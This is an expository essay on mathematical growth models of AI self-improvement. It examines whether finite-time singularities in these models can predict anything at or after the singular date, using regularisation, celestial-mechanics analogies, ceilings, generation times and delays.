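# What Models of AI Progress Can Predict at and after a Finite-Time Singularity

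## Growth models that reach infinity at a finite date

A finite-time singularity is a date at which some quantity in a mathematical model becomes infinite. Several models of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) contain one. In them, AI systems take over designing better AI systems, each improvement speeds up the search for the next, and capability passes every finite level before a date that can be calculated from the model's parameters. We call this date the singular date, or T*.

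The reasoning goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good did not write a growth equation. Five years earlier, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot had extrapolated world population and found that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026, as *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

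Futurists use the word "singularity" for many things, so a date predicted for one is not necessarily a T*. Kendiukhov's *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) distinguishes a weak singularity, where machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, where machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time. Linear growth can produce the weak kind. The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones draw a similar distinction in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In a "Type I" growth explosion, growth rates rise without bound but output is finite at every moment, so there is no T*. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite T*. On their reading, Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay popularised the word "singularity", seems to have predicted Type II, while Ray Kurzweil's date of around 2045 seems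 to be for Type I.

### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

Under exponential growth, the speed at which a quantity A grows is proportional to its size, dA/dt = kA, so every doubling takes the same length of time. Logistic growth, dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), starts out almost the same way but levels off at a ceiling, K. Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, for the same reason that 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to 2.

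All the curves in the table start at 1 and double in the first year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 10, and each doubling on the hyperbola takes half as long as the last.

| Time (years) | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.75 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 8 |
| 1.99 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 200 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.6 | infinite |
| 8 | 256 | 9.9 | – |

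Most of the hyperbola's rise comes at the very end. It takes a year and three quarters to reach 8, then climbs to 200 in under three months. It has no entry for year 8.

Superexponential growth eventually overtakes every exponential. Hyperbolic growth is the kind that also reaches infinity at a finite date. The two are easy to confuse because they coincide in the most common family of models. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that superexponential growth need not be hyperbolic, using the equation dA/dt = A·log(A). The growth rate keeps rising and A becomes an exponential of an exponential, but A is finite on every date. Growth has a singular date exactly when the total time needed to climb from the starting level to infinity is finite. That total is the sum of the times taken by each small gain in A, where each time is the gain divided by the speed at that level.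 Under A·log(A) the sum grows without limit, so evidence that AI progress is speeding up, even if it outpaces every exponential, would not by itself establish a T*.

### How AI research closes the loop

The usual starting point for AI is an equation from the economics of innovation, the idea production function of Jones (1995), whose *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* tried to reconcile theories of research-driven growth with the record of industrialised economies. In the notation that Ord uses, it reads

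dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β).

A is the stock of ideas or the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ determines how much research output rises when more people work at once. Jones took it to be at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and get in one another's way. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. With a fixed number of researchers and a positive β, technology grows more slowly than any exponential. Long-run growth in Jones's model therefore depends on a growing population to supply more researchers.

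Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, hold the stock of computer hardware constant and ask what software improvements alone could do once AI systems can perform all of AI research and development (R&D). Better software lets the same chips run more or better automated researchers, which in turn improve the software, though diminishing returns slow this feedback loop.

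To put this into the equation, let A be the efficiency of AI software and let research labour be proportional to it, L = C·A, where C is the fixed amount of computing power. Substituting for L gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^λ · A^(1−β) = c · A^(1+ε), with c = δ·C^λ and ε = λ − β.

This equation differs from Jones's only in the source of the labour. A now enters both as the knowledge that research builds on and as the workforce that does the research, so the growth exponent on A, 1 + ε, can exceed 1, which happens when λ is larger than β. Economists often express the same condition through the returns ratio r = λ/β. When r is above 1, the gains from a larger workforce outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Aghion and colleagues reach an equation of this form by automating every task in the production of ideas. They also doubt that the exponent must exceed 1, since an AI may be better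 than a human researcher at finding ideas without increasing the number of ideas there are to find.

Solving the equation takes one integration. The time needed to climb from the starting level A0 to a level A is the sum of all the small gains dA, each divided by the speed c·A^(1+ε):

t = (A0^(−ε) − A^(−ε)) / (ε·c).

Suppose ε is above 0 and let A grow without limit. The term A^(−ε) shrinks to nothing, and the time settles at a finite value:

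T* = 1 / (ε · c · A0^ε).

The same solution can be rearranged to give the whole path up to that date: A(t) = A0 · (1 − t/T*)^(−1/ε). If ε is 0, the path is an ordinary exponential, and if ε is negative, growth slows down. Neither case has a singular date.

The quantity c·A0^ε in the formula for T* is the initial growth rate, so the time until the singular date is 1 divided by the product of ε and the current growth rate. The same rule gives the time remaining at any later moment, so when growth is ten times as fast as at the start, one tenth of the original wait is left. The wait is counted from full automation, because until then human researchers still supply some of the labour. In Kendiukhov's model, progress is exponential while humans do the engineering and becomes hyperbolic once AI matches them. With illustrative numbers, the first phase lasts about ten years and the second a little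 over two.

### Solomonoff's halving example

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of machine learning, considered what would happen if AI systems did the research that makes computers faster. In Ord's retelling, computing speed has been doubling every two years. Once the researchers are programs running on those computers, each doubling of speed makes them work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. The first doubling takes 2 years, the second 1 year, the third half a year, and by the end of 4 years there have been infinitely many. In the notation above this is ε = 1, the case in which researchers never duplicate work and ideas never get harder to find. Ord points out that neither condition has held in the history of computing, since the steady improvement of chips has needed more and more labour and capital.

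In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that computing costs halve every four years at first, and that the halving time falls to two years once the artificial research community is as large as the human one. His equations also include a rate of spending on new machines. Depending on that rate, the model reaches infinity after anything from under five to more than 21 years, and after about 11 in the case he thought reasonable. He did not take the infinity literally, but he thought the research community was very likely to grow a hundredfold in those 11 years. He explained that infinities of this sort usually indicate that the equations stop being valid near that point. The assumption he trusted least was that the cost of computation would keep falling exponentially.

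### The model of Chan and colleagues

The most prominent recent use of the feedback equation is in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it mainly argues that governments should prepare. It defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, a definition that does not involve infinity.

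In their supplementary material, Chan and colleagues write dA/dt = A^(1−β)·E^λ, where A is software quality and E is effective research labour, leaving out possible bottlenecks from computing power and data. They then set E = kA and offer two justifications. If software improves by making AI systems cheaper to run, a developer can run proportionally more of them, so E = kA follows directly. If it improves by making training more efficient, the developer gets more capable systems rather than more of them, and E = kA also requires the effective number of researchers to rise in proportion to capability, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

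They average central estimates from an earlier study of three subfields of AI research to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so ε is 0.39 and r is about 1.39. This λ is above 1, but Jones's reason for the exponent, duplicated effort, would keep it at or below 1. With λ = 1 and β = 1.01, the model would have no singular date. That comparison is rough, since capping λ at 1 in the estimation would presumably change β too, but it shows how much the existence of T* can depend on one fitted number.

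The first doubling takes about 4.5 months, based on separate estimates of how quickly software progress alone doubles training efficiency. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 0.763 times as long as the one before. The next three take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. Chan and colleagues add up nine doublings and find that after about 17 months, AI progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of progress at the present pace would take about five weeks. They assume that r stays at its estimated level and that no other bottleneck appears.

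They stop there, but the series can run on. The sum of all the doublings, infinitely many of them, is

4.5 / (1 − 0.763) = 19.0 months.

After twenty doublings, software quality is about a million times its starting level, and infinitely many more doublings must occur in the next two and a half days or so. Li and colleagues work out the same example and get 19.00 months, but they caution that the result depends on how the published figure of 4.5 months is read. If it describes only the growth rate at the starting moment, rather than the actual length of the first doubling, then growth speeds up during that doubling, which takes 3.94 months, and T* falls to 16.65 months, more than two months earlier.

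Chan and colleagues do not believe either date. They write that models of this kind "break down in the limit", where they turn infinite labour into infinite progress in finite time. They give physical reasons: some problems have to be solved in sequence, and hardware can only operate so fast. They add in a note that r must eventually drop below 1 as progress meets computational and physical limits, though nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. They are also wary of the equation well before progress becomes infinite, because economists have checked it against growth of a few percent a year, while an intelligence explosion would mean growth at double-digit rates or higher.

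The tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues report and the infinity that they reject are about two months apart on the same curve. They acknowledge that the equation must fail somewhere before T*, but they do not say where, and nothing in the equation itself shows when to stop trusting it.

Ord doubts that anyone working on such models expects a real infinity. He still defends the models, arguing that a hyperbola that fits for a limited time may fit over an enormous range of capability, and that a singular date can show, as singularities do in physics, that some unmodelled process must take over before then. Kendiukhov likewise treats the infinity as an idealised marker for a change of regime, after which the relations that produced the earlier data no longer hold, and expects forecasting beyond it to be impossible. Both positions make T* useful as a warning about the period before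 it. A separate question is what, if anything, can be predicted about T* and later from such a model and its data. An answer must be determinate, meaning that every continuation past T* that the model and data allow gives the same prediction, whether that is a single number or a probability distribution.

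## What the equations say at and after the singular date

Determinacy means that all admitted continuations agree. It is easily confused with determinism and predictability. A model is deterministic if its present state fixes all its later states. A system is predictable if a forecaster can work out in practice what it will do.

Quantum theory gives the probability that a radioactive atom will decay within the next hour, but not the moment at which it will decay. The theory is therefore not deterministic, but its prediction is determinate, because everyone who applies the theory gets the same probability. The motion of a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another) is determinate but, in practice, unpredictable. Under Newton's laws, only one future can follow from an exactly specified start, but a forecaster who rounds off the starting angle will soon be badly wrong.

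The growth equation dA/dt = c·A^(1+ε) gives no determinate predictions for dates after T*, even though it involves no chance and can be solved on paper.

### Where the solution ends

By a standard theorem for equations of this kind, if the rate of change depends smoothly on the state, exactly one solution passes through each starting state, and it has a maximal interval of existence, the longest stretch of time over which it can continue. *Smoothed dynamics in the central field problem* (Santoprete and Stoica, 2009) states the theorem for a body moving around a centre of attraction. The solution exists and is unique on an interval [0, t*), which excludes t* itself, and if t* is finite, the solution has a singularity there.

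For the hyperbola the interval is [0, T*). Two forecasters who agree on A0, c and ε must therefore agree on A at every date before T*. The solution does not extend to T*, because A exceeds any given finite level at some earlier date. The equation does not support the common but stronger claim that A "is infinite at T*".

The closed formula, A(t) = A0·(1 − t/T*)^(−1/ε), is not a reliable guide to what happens after the singular date T*, although it can still be evaluated there. At t = 2T*, for example, the bracket equals −1, so the formula gives A0 if ε = 1/2, −A0 if ε = 1, and an imaginary number if ε = 2.

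| ε | A at 2T* according to the formula |
|---|---|
| 1 | −A0 |
| 0.5 | A0 |
| 0.39 | (−0.20 − 0.98i) · A0 |

With ε = 1, capability is hugely negative just after T* and then climbs towards zero. This branch satisfies the growth equation, but it is a separate solution on its own time interval, and nothing connects it to the one that ended at T*. With ε = 0.5, the formula gives a positive capability that falls over time, although the equation allows only growth. With ε = 0.39, which comes from the estimates of Chan and colleagues, it gives a complex number, in which i is the square root of −1. (A negative number has several fractional powers, and the table shows the standard choice.) The result after T* is therefore negative, positive or complex depending on whether 1/ε is odd, even or not a whole number, which is an accident of arithmetic and carries no information about AI.

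### Ways of extending the solution

One convention is that A stays infinite after the singular date. Li and colleagues adopt it in their random version of the feedback loop, where improvements arrive one at a time, after waits that tend to shorten as capability rises. When r is above 1, infinitely many improvements arrive within a finite time, and the model sets A = ∞ from then on. Li and colleagues also call the process minimal, meaning that "nothing is defined after the first explosion". The infinity therefore only marks where the model stops. The model generates each improvement from the current level of capability, and an infinite sequence of improvements has no last member to determine that level.

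Alternatively, capability could restart from some finite level B. The equation then gives another singular date, 1/(ε·c·B^ε) later. In the example from Chan and colleagues, where the first wait is 19.0 months, restarting from the original level would produce an explosion every 19.0 months. Restarting from ten times that level would produce one about every 7.7 months. The equation determines everything about these cycles except B, so a modeller has to add a rule for B or a probability distribution to draw it from. Any such choice is equally compatible with the equation.

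A change of variable looks more promising. Define u = A^(−ε), which shrinks as capability grows. Differentiating gives

du/dt = −ε·A^(−ε−1)·dA/dt = −ε·c,

so u falls in a straight line. It reaches zero at T* and goes on falling at the same speed, with no sign that anything has happened. But zero corresponds to infinite capability, and to turn a negative u back into capability one has to compute u^(−1/ε), which returns the same negative and complex values as before. The variable u has a determinate future, but only its positive values correspond to a level of capability.

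### A test for continuations

The equation's solution stops at the singular date, so each of these extensions is someone's choice. A more disciplined approach is to test whether the model itself implies a particular continuation. We first change the model slightly so that its quantity stays finite and the solution continues past the singular date. This change is called a regularisation. We then make the change smaller and smaller, so that the model approaches the original, and see what the solution after the singular date tends towards. If every admissible regularisation leads to the same limit, that limit can reasonably be considered the model's own prediction.

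Shock waves show how this can work. In the equations for an ideal fluid without friction, a smooth wave can steepen until its velocity jumps from one value to another at a single point. After that the equations have many solutions. In one dimension, physicists choose among them by adding a little viscosity and letting it go to zero, as Drivas and Mailybaev (2018) recall in *"Life after death" in ordinary differential equations with a non-Lipschitz singularity*. For the Burgers equation, the simplest model of such a shock, ordinary viscosity and a modified form called hyper-viscosity lead to the same shock. The procedure also makes physical sense because real fluids have some viscosity.

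The test's weakness is that somebody has to decide which small changes are "admissible", and the result can depend on that decision.

### Collisions between two and three bodies

Celestial mechanics has the best-studied examples of both outcomes. Suppose two point masses fall towards each other along a line. Let x be the distance between them and M their combined mass, in units that make the gravitational constant 1. Newton's law gives d²x/dt² = −M/x². As x approaches zero, the force and the speed grow without bound, and the maximal interval of existence ends.

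*Understanding the Dynamics of Collision and Near-Collision Motions in the N-Body Problem* (Bakker, 2012) works through the classical method for continuing the solution past the collision. The method replaces the distance x with a variable w, where w² = x, and replaces ordinary time t with a clock s that runs faster as the bodies approach, where ds/dt = 1/x. Conservation of energy then gives (dw/ds)² = M/2 at the collision, so w changes at a finite rate. If the total energy is negative, w oscillates like a weight on a spring and passes through zero from positive to negative. The distance w² therefore falls to zero and grows again, and the bodies bounce apart without losing energy.

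The trick works for gravity but not for growth, even though u crosses zero smoothly, as w does. Squaring w removes its minus sign, so a negative w still represents a real distance. Newton's law is also symmetric in time, so the outward half of the bounce, which is the inward half run backwards, obeys the same law. A hyperbola run backwards describes a falling capability, which the growth equation rules out.

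The bounce also passes the test of agreeing with neighbouring motions, which Bakker makes part of the definition of a successful continuation. If the bodies have a tiny sideways speed, they miss each other and no singularity occurs. Each body swings round the other and heads back almost the way it came. As the sideways speed shrinks to zero, these near misses approach the bounce, whichever side the bodies pass on.

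A different small change gives a different result. Astronomers who simulate galaxies often soften gravity by replacing the distance x in the formula for potential energy with √(x² + δ²), which keeps the pull finite even at zero distance. However small δ is, two softened bodies with no sideways speed pass straight through each other instead of bouncing. *On the regularization of the collision solutions of the one-center problem* (Castelli and Terracini, 2009) reports a proof by Bellettini, Fusco and Gronchi that, for gravity, some coordinated ways of shrinking the softening and the sideways motion together give a continuous continuation. There is no single limit if the two shrink independently.

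So even two-body collisions pass only if near misses are admissible and softening is not. A good argument for that choice is that a near miss obeys Newton's law exactly and a softened body does not. Santoprete and Stoica separate the two operations for a similar reason, reserving the word "regularization" for the change of variables and calling the altered force "smoothing". They found that smoothing also creates orbits that the original law does not have when the attraction rises steeply enough at short distances, more steeply than gravity does.

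Triple collisions generally fail the test even without softening. In 1974 Richard McGehee showed that when three bodies meet at a point, there is generally no way to continue the motion that is consistent with nearby motions. Two near-triple collisions that start almost identically can end very differently, so the near misses do not converge as the miss distance goes to zero. *On the C^(8/3)-Regularisation of Simultaneous Binary Collisions in the Collinear 4-Body Problem* (2019) gives a strong form of McGehee's result, that the motion has no continuous extension through a triple collision. Newton's laws determine the motion as long as the bodies stay apart, but not what happens after a triple collision.

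McGehee also found variables in which the triple collision no longer makes the equations singular. *Symmetric Regularization, Reduction and Blow-Up of the Planar Three-Body Problem* (2012) explains that the bodies reach the collision in finite Newtonian time but take infinitely long to reach it in the new time variable. The new equations therefore still don't describe any motion after the collision.

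Unlike either kind of collision, the growth equation has no nearby solutions that avoid the singularity. Bakker cites a theorem of Donald Saari that bodies which do not all move along one line have zero probability of colliding, so mathematicians can compare a solution that ends in collision with many nearby ones that do not. In the growth equation, if ε is above 0, every positive starting level leads to infinity, and a slightly different A0 only moves T* a little. Carrying capability past the singular date requires altering the law itself, as softening does, and the unaltered law has no solutions beyond T* against which to check the alteration.

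### When the limit is unique

Drivas and Mailybaev show that altering the law can determine what happens afterwards for a class of equations that violate the Lipschitz condition at a single point. This condition limits how sharply the speed can change from one state to the next, and the uniqueness theorem requires it. In a textbook case, dx/dt = x^(1/3), the condition fails at x = 0 because the curve x^(1/3) is infinitely steep there. Starting from x = 0, one solution stays at zero forever. Others stay there until an arbitrary time t1 and then leave in either direction, along x = ±[(2/3)·(t − t1)]^(3/2). All of them satisfy the equation at every moment.

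Drivas and Mailybaev study systems with any number of dimensions and one such point at the origin. Solutions are unique until they reach the origin, which some do in finite time, and after that they can continue in infinitely many ways. To regularise the system, Drivas and Mailybaev replace the law inside a small ball of radius ν around the origin with a smooth one. The altered system has exactly one solution for all time, and they then let ν shrink to zero.

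The limit as the ball shrinks depends first on whether the replacement law keeps the solution in the ball or makes it leave. If the solution stays, the limit is a solution that remains at the origin forever. If it leaves, the limit may not depend on the details of the replacement law at all. On a clock that runs very fast near the origin, the time between leaving the ball and any fixed later date grows without limit as the ball shrinks, which gives the direction of travel time to settle. If it settles on one stable outward direction, the limit is the same whatever happened inside the ball.

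One of their examples is a flow in the plane in which every solution that starts to the left of the vertical axis reaches the origin. They replace the equation inside a small ball around the origin. One replacement law, built around the vector (1, −2), expels the solution. As the ball shrinks to a point, the solution leaves along the positive horizontal axis, at distance [(2/3)·(t − t_b)]^(3/2) from the origin, where t_b is the time it arrived. All the solutions from the left continue along this path, and small changes to the replacement law do not affect it. A law built around the vector (1, 1.3) instead traps them all. The continuation is therefore unique only among regularisations that expel solutions, and the equation outside the ball does not determine whether to use one of these.

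In intermediate cases, the direction of travel keeps circling instead of settling, and the limit depends on which sequence of sizes the ball shrinks through. Drivas and Mailybaev give a three-dimensional example where the possible limits all lie on the surface of a cone. These limits form a one-parameter family, a vanishingly small part of all the solutions that leave the origin, so the equation greatly restricts what can happen after the singularity but doesn't determine it.

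When an equation has many possible solutions after a singularity, adding random noise can sometimes determine the probability of each. For example, suppose x starts at zero and follows dx/dt = x^(1/3) with a small amount of noise added. In the limit as the noise shrinks to nothing, the solution leaves zero immediately, moving left or right with equal probability. *Statistical determinism in non-Lipschitz dynamical systems* (2020) proves a similar result for a class of singular systems, in which a vanishing random disturbance leads to one definite probability distribution after the singularity. Mathematicians call this effect spontaneous stochasticity. A distribution of this kind would be a legitimate forecast for the period after T*.

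### The test applied to the hyperbola

In the growth equation the singularity sits at infinity, but taking reciprocals moves it to zero. If v = 1/A, then

dv/dt = −c·v^(1−ε),

and v reaches zero at T*. For ε between 0 and 1 this is the same kind of singular point as the one in dx/dt = x^(1/3), except that the flow runs inwards. The difference matters, because the uniqueness result needs an outgoing direction for the solution to settle on. Here every positive v moves towards zero, and a negative v does not stand for any level of capability. There is no way out for the theorem to select.

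One can still regularise and look at the limits, and the case ε = 1 is enough to show what goes wrong. Choose units in which A0, c and T* all equal 1, so that A(t) = 1/(1 − t). One natural regularisation is a ceiling K:

dA/dt = A²·(1 − A/K).

Capability follows the hyperbola at first, levels off near K at about the singular date, and stays there. Another is a peak,

A(t) = 1/√((T* − t)² + τ²),

which follows the hyperbola upwards, reaches a greatest height of 1/τ at T*, and comes down again as fast as it went up. Raising K without limit, or narrowing the peak by letting τ go to zero, brings back the original hyperbola before T*.

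| Highest level reached | Ceiling, at T*/2 | Peak, at T*/2 | Ceiling, at 2T* | Peak, at 2T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.77 | 1.96 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.97 | 2.00 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| No limit | 2 | 2 | infinite | 1 |

Halfway to the singular date T*, both curves converge on the same value, as the uniqueness theorem requires. At 2T*, their limits differ. As the ceiling on one curve rises, A becomes infinite at every date after T*. As the peak of the other narrows, A becomes infinite only at T* and equals 1/(t − T*) afterwards, falling back to its starting value by 2T*. The model therefore does not determine what happens after T*.

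Stricter conditions on which regularisations are admissible would rule some out, but it is less clear that they would leave a determinate answer. As τ → 0, the curve (T* − t)/((T* − t)² + τ²) also tends to the hyperbola before T*, and to the negative branch of the closed formula after it. A measure of software efficiency cannot be negative, so we can reject this curve. The peak is harder to reject because it stays positive throughout.

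A defender of the equation might insist that the speed of growth depend only on A. Capability could then never rise and later fall, because it would have to fall through a level at which the law makes it rise. Under this restriction, every regularisation that approaches the original law from below or above gives the same limit, infinite capability from T* onwards, so the equation passes the test.

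Ord doubts that anybody in the field believes the surviving prediction. The restriction also adds an assumption about the region near T*, where Chan and colleagues expect the equation to fail. Once growth also depends on a second quantity, such as computing power or data, capability can rise and then fall, especially if growth can use up or damage that quantity.

Nor does a peak need an artificial law that mentions the date. In the same units, the peaked curve satisfies

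d²A/dt² = 2A³ − 3τ²A⁵.

The hyperbola satisfies this equation if the last term is left out. That term is negligible when capability is far below 1/τ, so a modeller working from those levels would have no reason to include it. As capability nears 1/τ, however, the term makes it collapse instead of explode.

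## Why the data before the date do not select what follows

Most people who build these models expect something to intervene before T* and keep growth finite. If they are right, the world will be in some definite state at T* and afterwards, even though the growth equation has no solution there. A forecaster might try to infer that state from earlier growth data. In the regularisation test, we used the ceiling K as a mathematical device and sent it to infinity. From here on, K stands for an actual limit on capability, and the forecaster has to estimate its value or determine whether such a limit exists at all.

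### Ceilings

Ord lists several kinds of ceiling at very different heights. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose an unbalanced game, and could not predict every chaotic system. Resources may set a lower limit, since the solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion or so stars and expansion beyond it would be slow. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of the chips it runs on. Training data may be missing for skills that people cannot easily put into words. An explosion could also stall below all of these levels because the AI system that started it had some weakness.

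Ord notes that people discussing intelligence explosions sometimes assume the process stops only at the limits of intelligence, rather than at a lower ceiling, and then describe the result as omniscient or perfectly rational. He adds that two explosions could end at different levels.

A ceiling adds a term to the growth equation. If f(A) is the speed of growth without a ceiling, the speed with one is f(A) − g(A), where g is negligible at the starting level and rises to equal f at some higher level A*. The term g might represent a shortage of further improvements, or the difficulty of running an increasingly large and complex system.

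The equation that economists use has no term for a ceiling on A. Its exponents λ and β stay the same through every doubling of A, so diminishing returns can slow growth but never stop it. Even precise estimates of λ and β therefore give no estimate of a ceiling, and modellers who want one have to add it themselves. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, make the distance to the fundamental limits of computational efficiency one of three factors that govern their model. They estimate a probability of about 60 percent that the explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress into one, but warn that their results are "significantly influenced by guesswork and subjective judgement".

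### The blow-up condition

Changes much weaker than a ceiling can also remove the singular date. If capability grows at speed f(A), the climb from A0 to infinity takes

T* = ∫ dA / f(A), integrated from A0 to ∞.

Ord's blow-up condition is that this integral is finite. The speed f(A) must also stay above zero at every level from A0 upwards, or capability would stop growing at a finite level. With f(A) = c·A^(1+ε), the integral gives the formula for T* derived earlier.

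With f(A) = A·log A, the superexponential case mentioned earlier, the integral diverges very slowly. If capability starts at e, the base of natural logarithms (about 2.7), it takes log(log A) units of time to reach A. It reaches 10^100 after 5.4 units and remains finite at every later date. Multiplying f by another log A makes the integral converge. With f(A) = A·(log A)², reaching A takes 1 − 1/log A units, so capability passes 10^100 at time 0.996 and the singular date is 1.

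Ord suggests that A·log A could arise if the number of AI researchers were proportional to A and each one's output rose with the logarithm of their number, because researchers learn a little from each other. He reports that Kurzweil also preferred this form to powers above 1, because Kurzweil could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge. Ord thinks a continuous equation is unlikely to take exactly this form, since duplicated work or ideas that are harder to find could easily slow growth below it.

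Anyone who fitted a power law to data from a process of this kind would predict a singular date, although the process has none. The growth exponent that best fits A·log A near a level A is 1 + 1/log A. This is above 1 at every level, so the fitted power law always has a singular date. At A = 13 the exponent is 1.39, the value implied by the estimates of Chan and colleagues, and it falls to 1.14 at A = 1,000 and 1.07 at A = 1,000,000.

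Li and colleagues prove that when equal-sized improvements arrive at random, the same integral still determines whether capability explodes, provided that the arrival rate only rises or only falls with capability. If the rate rises at first but then saturates, then with probability 1 the process has no singular date.

### Feedback that takes time

In the growth equation, each improvement speeds up research immediately, but AI systems improve in rounds. Developers design a system, train it, and only then use it to help design the next one. Ord shows that the length of a round, called the generation time, matters more than the size of the improvements.

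Suppose that every round takes a year and adds A² to capability A. In continuous time, this rule produces a hyperbola. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five years. This is much faster than exponential growth. But only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so there is no T*.

This example has all the usual signs of an approaching singularity. Capability doubles once in the first year and nearly eleven times in the fifth, so the doubling time has fallen from a year to about five weeks, and it will keep falling towards zero. A forecaster who tracked only doubling times might well expect a singular date.

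For growth in rounds, let T_n be the length of round n and A_n the capability at its end. Ord's theorem states that capability has a singular date exactly when the sum T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … is finite and A_n grows without bound. Infinitely many rounds then fit into a finite time, and capability passes every level within that time. Both conditions are necessary, because only finitely many rounds finish before any given date if the sum is infinite, and capability never passes the bound if A_n is bounded.

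A loop that fails one requirement has no singular date, however easily it meets the other. Ord compares two loops. In the first, the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and each multiplies capability by 2^A. This loop has no singular date because its rounds shorten too slowly. In the second, round n lasts 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to capability. This loop does have a singular date, although its gains are small and shrinking.

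The difference between the two sets of generation times would be very hard to measure. The tenth round takes 0.100 units of time in the first loop and 0.098 in the second. After a million rounds, the total times are about 14.4 and 13.5 units. Yet the first loop goes on forever, while the second completes infinitely many rounds by about time 100.6.

### A floor on generation time

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. It can take an AI system only seconds to redesign its own scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks, but he expects the gains from that alone to run out quickly. Better methods of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a model, take months to design. A successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades.

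Eth and Davidson are more optimistic about shortening generation times. They point out that better algorithms have already made experiments and training runs more efficient, and argue that further improvements could keep speeding them up. That is a good reason to expect generation times to fall for a while. But a singularity at a finite date requires them to fall to zero, and Ord notes that Eth and Davidson do not suggest that such improvements could continue indefinitely.

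A floor on round length may not affect the data until shortly before the singular date. Suppose that the first round takes 26 weeks, each later round is 10 percent shorter, and every round doubles capability. The lengths add up to 260 weeks, so the singular date is week 260. Now suppose that no round can take less than one week. The first 31 rounds, which last about 250 weeks, are the same with or without this floor, so even perfect measurements of them could not reveal it. Afterwards capability doubles every week. By week 260 it is about a trillion times its starting level, and it keeps growing exponentially.

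The exponential growth in this example depends on the doubling. If each round added a fixed amount instead, capability would end up growing in a straight line. Ord finds a fixed proportion per round quite plausible, and he uses it to sketch the phases of an explosion:

0. Human researchers drive exponential progress.
1. AI systems take over more of the work, generation times fall towards machine speeds, and growth becomes superexponential.
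2. Generation times stop falling, and capability grows along a new, much faster exponential.
3. Capability nears a ceiling and levels off.

A hyperbola could fit the superexponential phase well, but the only event near its singular date might be a change to exponential growth.

### A fixed delay

Li and colleagues obtain a similar result from a delay in deployment. In their model, it takes a time D to put an improvement to work. The automated researchers active at time t therefore have the capability of an earlier date, A(t − D), but new ideas get harder to find as the latest level, A(t), rises:

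dA/dt = c · A(t)^(1−β) · (k·A(t − D))^λ.

They prove that for any D above zero, however small, A stays finite forever, whatever the value of r. The proof rests on a change of variable. If B = A^β, the equation becomes

dB/dt = C · B(t − D)^r, with C = β·c·k^λ.

Growth over the next D months now depends only on values of B from the previous D months. Those values are finite, so B rises by a finite amount, and the same argument applies to every later interval.

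When r is above 1, growth is still very fast, because in the long run log A is multiplied by r in every period of length D. With D = 3 months and r = 1.386, log A doubles about every 6.4 months. If capability had risen to a hundred times its starting level by some date late in this process, it would be about ten thousand times that level 6.4 months later and a hundred million times that level 6.4 months after that.

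A three-month delay would be visible early. With the growth rate that Li and colleagues use and a constant capability of 1 before the start, A reaches 1.46 after three months, compared with 1.66 without a delay. A one-day delay would still remove the singular date, but it would be practically invisible until capability was doubling every few days.

The theorem applies only to a fixed delay in this particular place in the equation. Li and colleagues caution that it does not cover systems with an additional, instantaneous feedback channel. Ord points out that an equation with a shrinking delay can have a singular date if the delay goes to zero fast enough, so the theorem does not settle the disagreement about generation times.

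### Deliberate limits and declines

People might also intervene. Ord mentions restrictions such as speed limits on monthly capability gains and compulsory pauses when AI systems reach set levels. A rule that halts development at 1,000 times today's capability does not change growth below that level, so a forecaster could learn about it from the law or company policy, but not from a growth curve that has only reached 500 times.

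Developers could also move AI labour from capabilities research to safety work or other uses. Li and colleagues find that moving a constant share only postpones the singular date T*, but moving a share that rises with capability can remove it. They let the share that remains in capabilities research shrink as (A/A0)^(−γ) and show that a singular date exists only if γ is below 1 − 1/r, which is about 0.28 for r = 1.386. At that threshold, growth would be exponential, and developers would divert 47 percent of the labour when capability has grown tenfold and 85 percent when it has grown a thousandfold. Such an allocation would depend on decisions that companies have yet to make.

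Capability could also peak and then fall if its growth depends on more than its current level. Ord notes that in equations of this kind, capability can dip before it goes to infinity. How plausible a lasting decline is depends on what A measures. Knowledge of efficient algorithms would be hard to lose, but the capability in use could fall much more easily because it needs working chips, electricity and permission to operate.

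### Three curves with almost the same past

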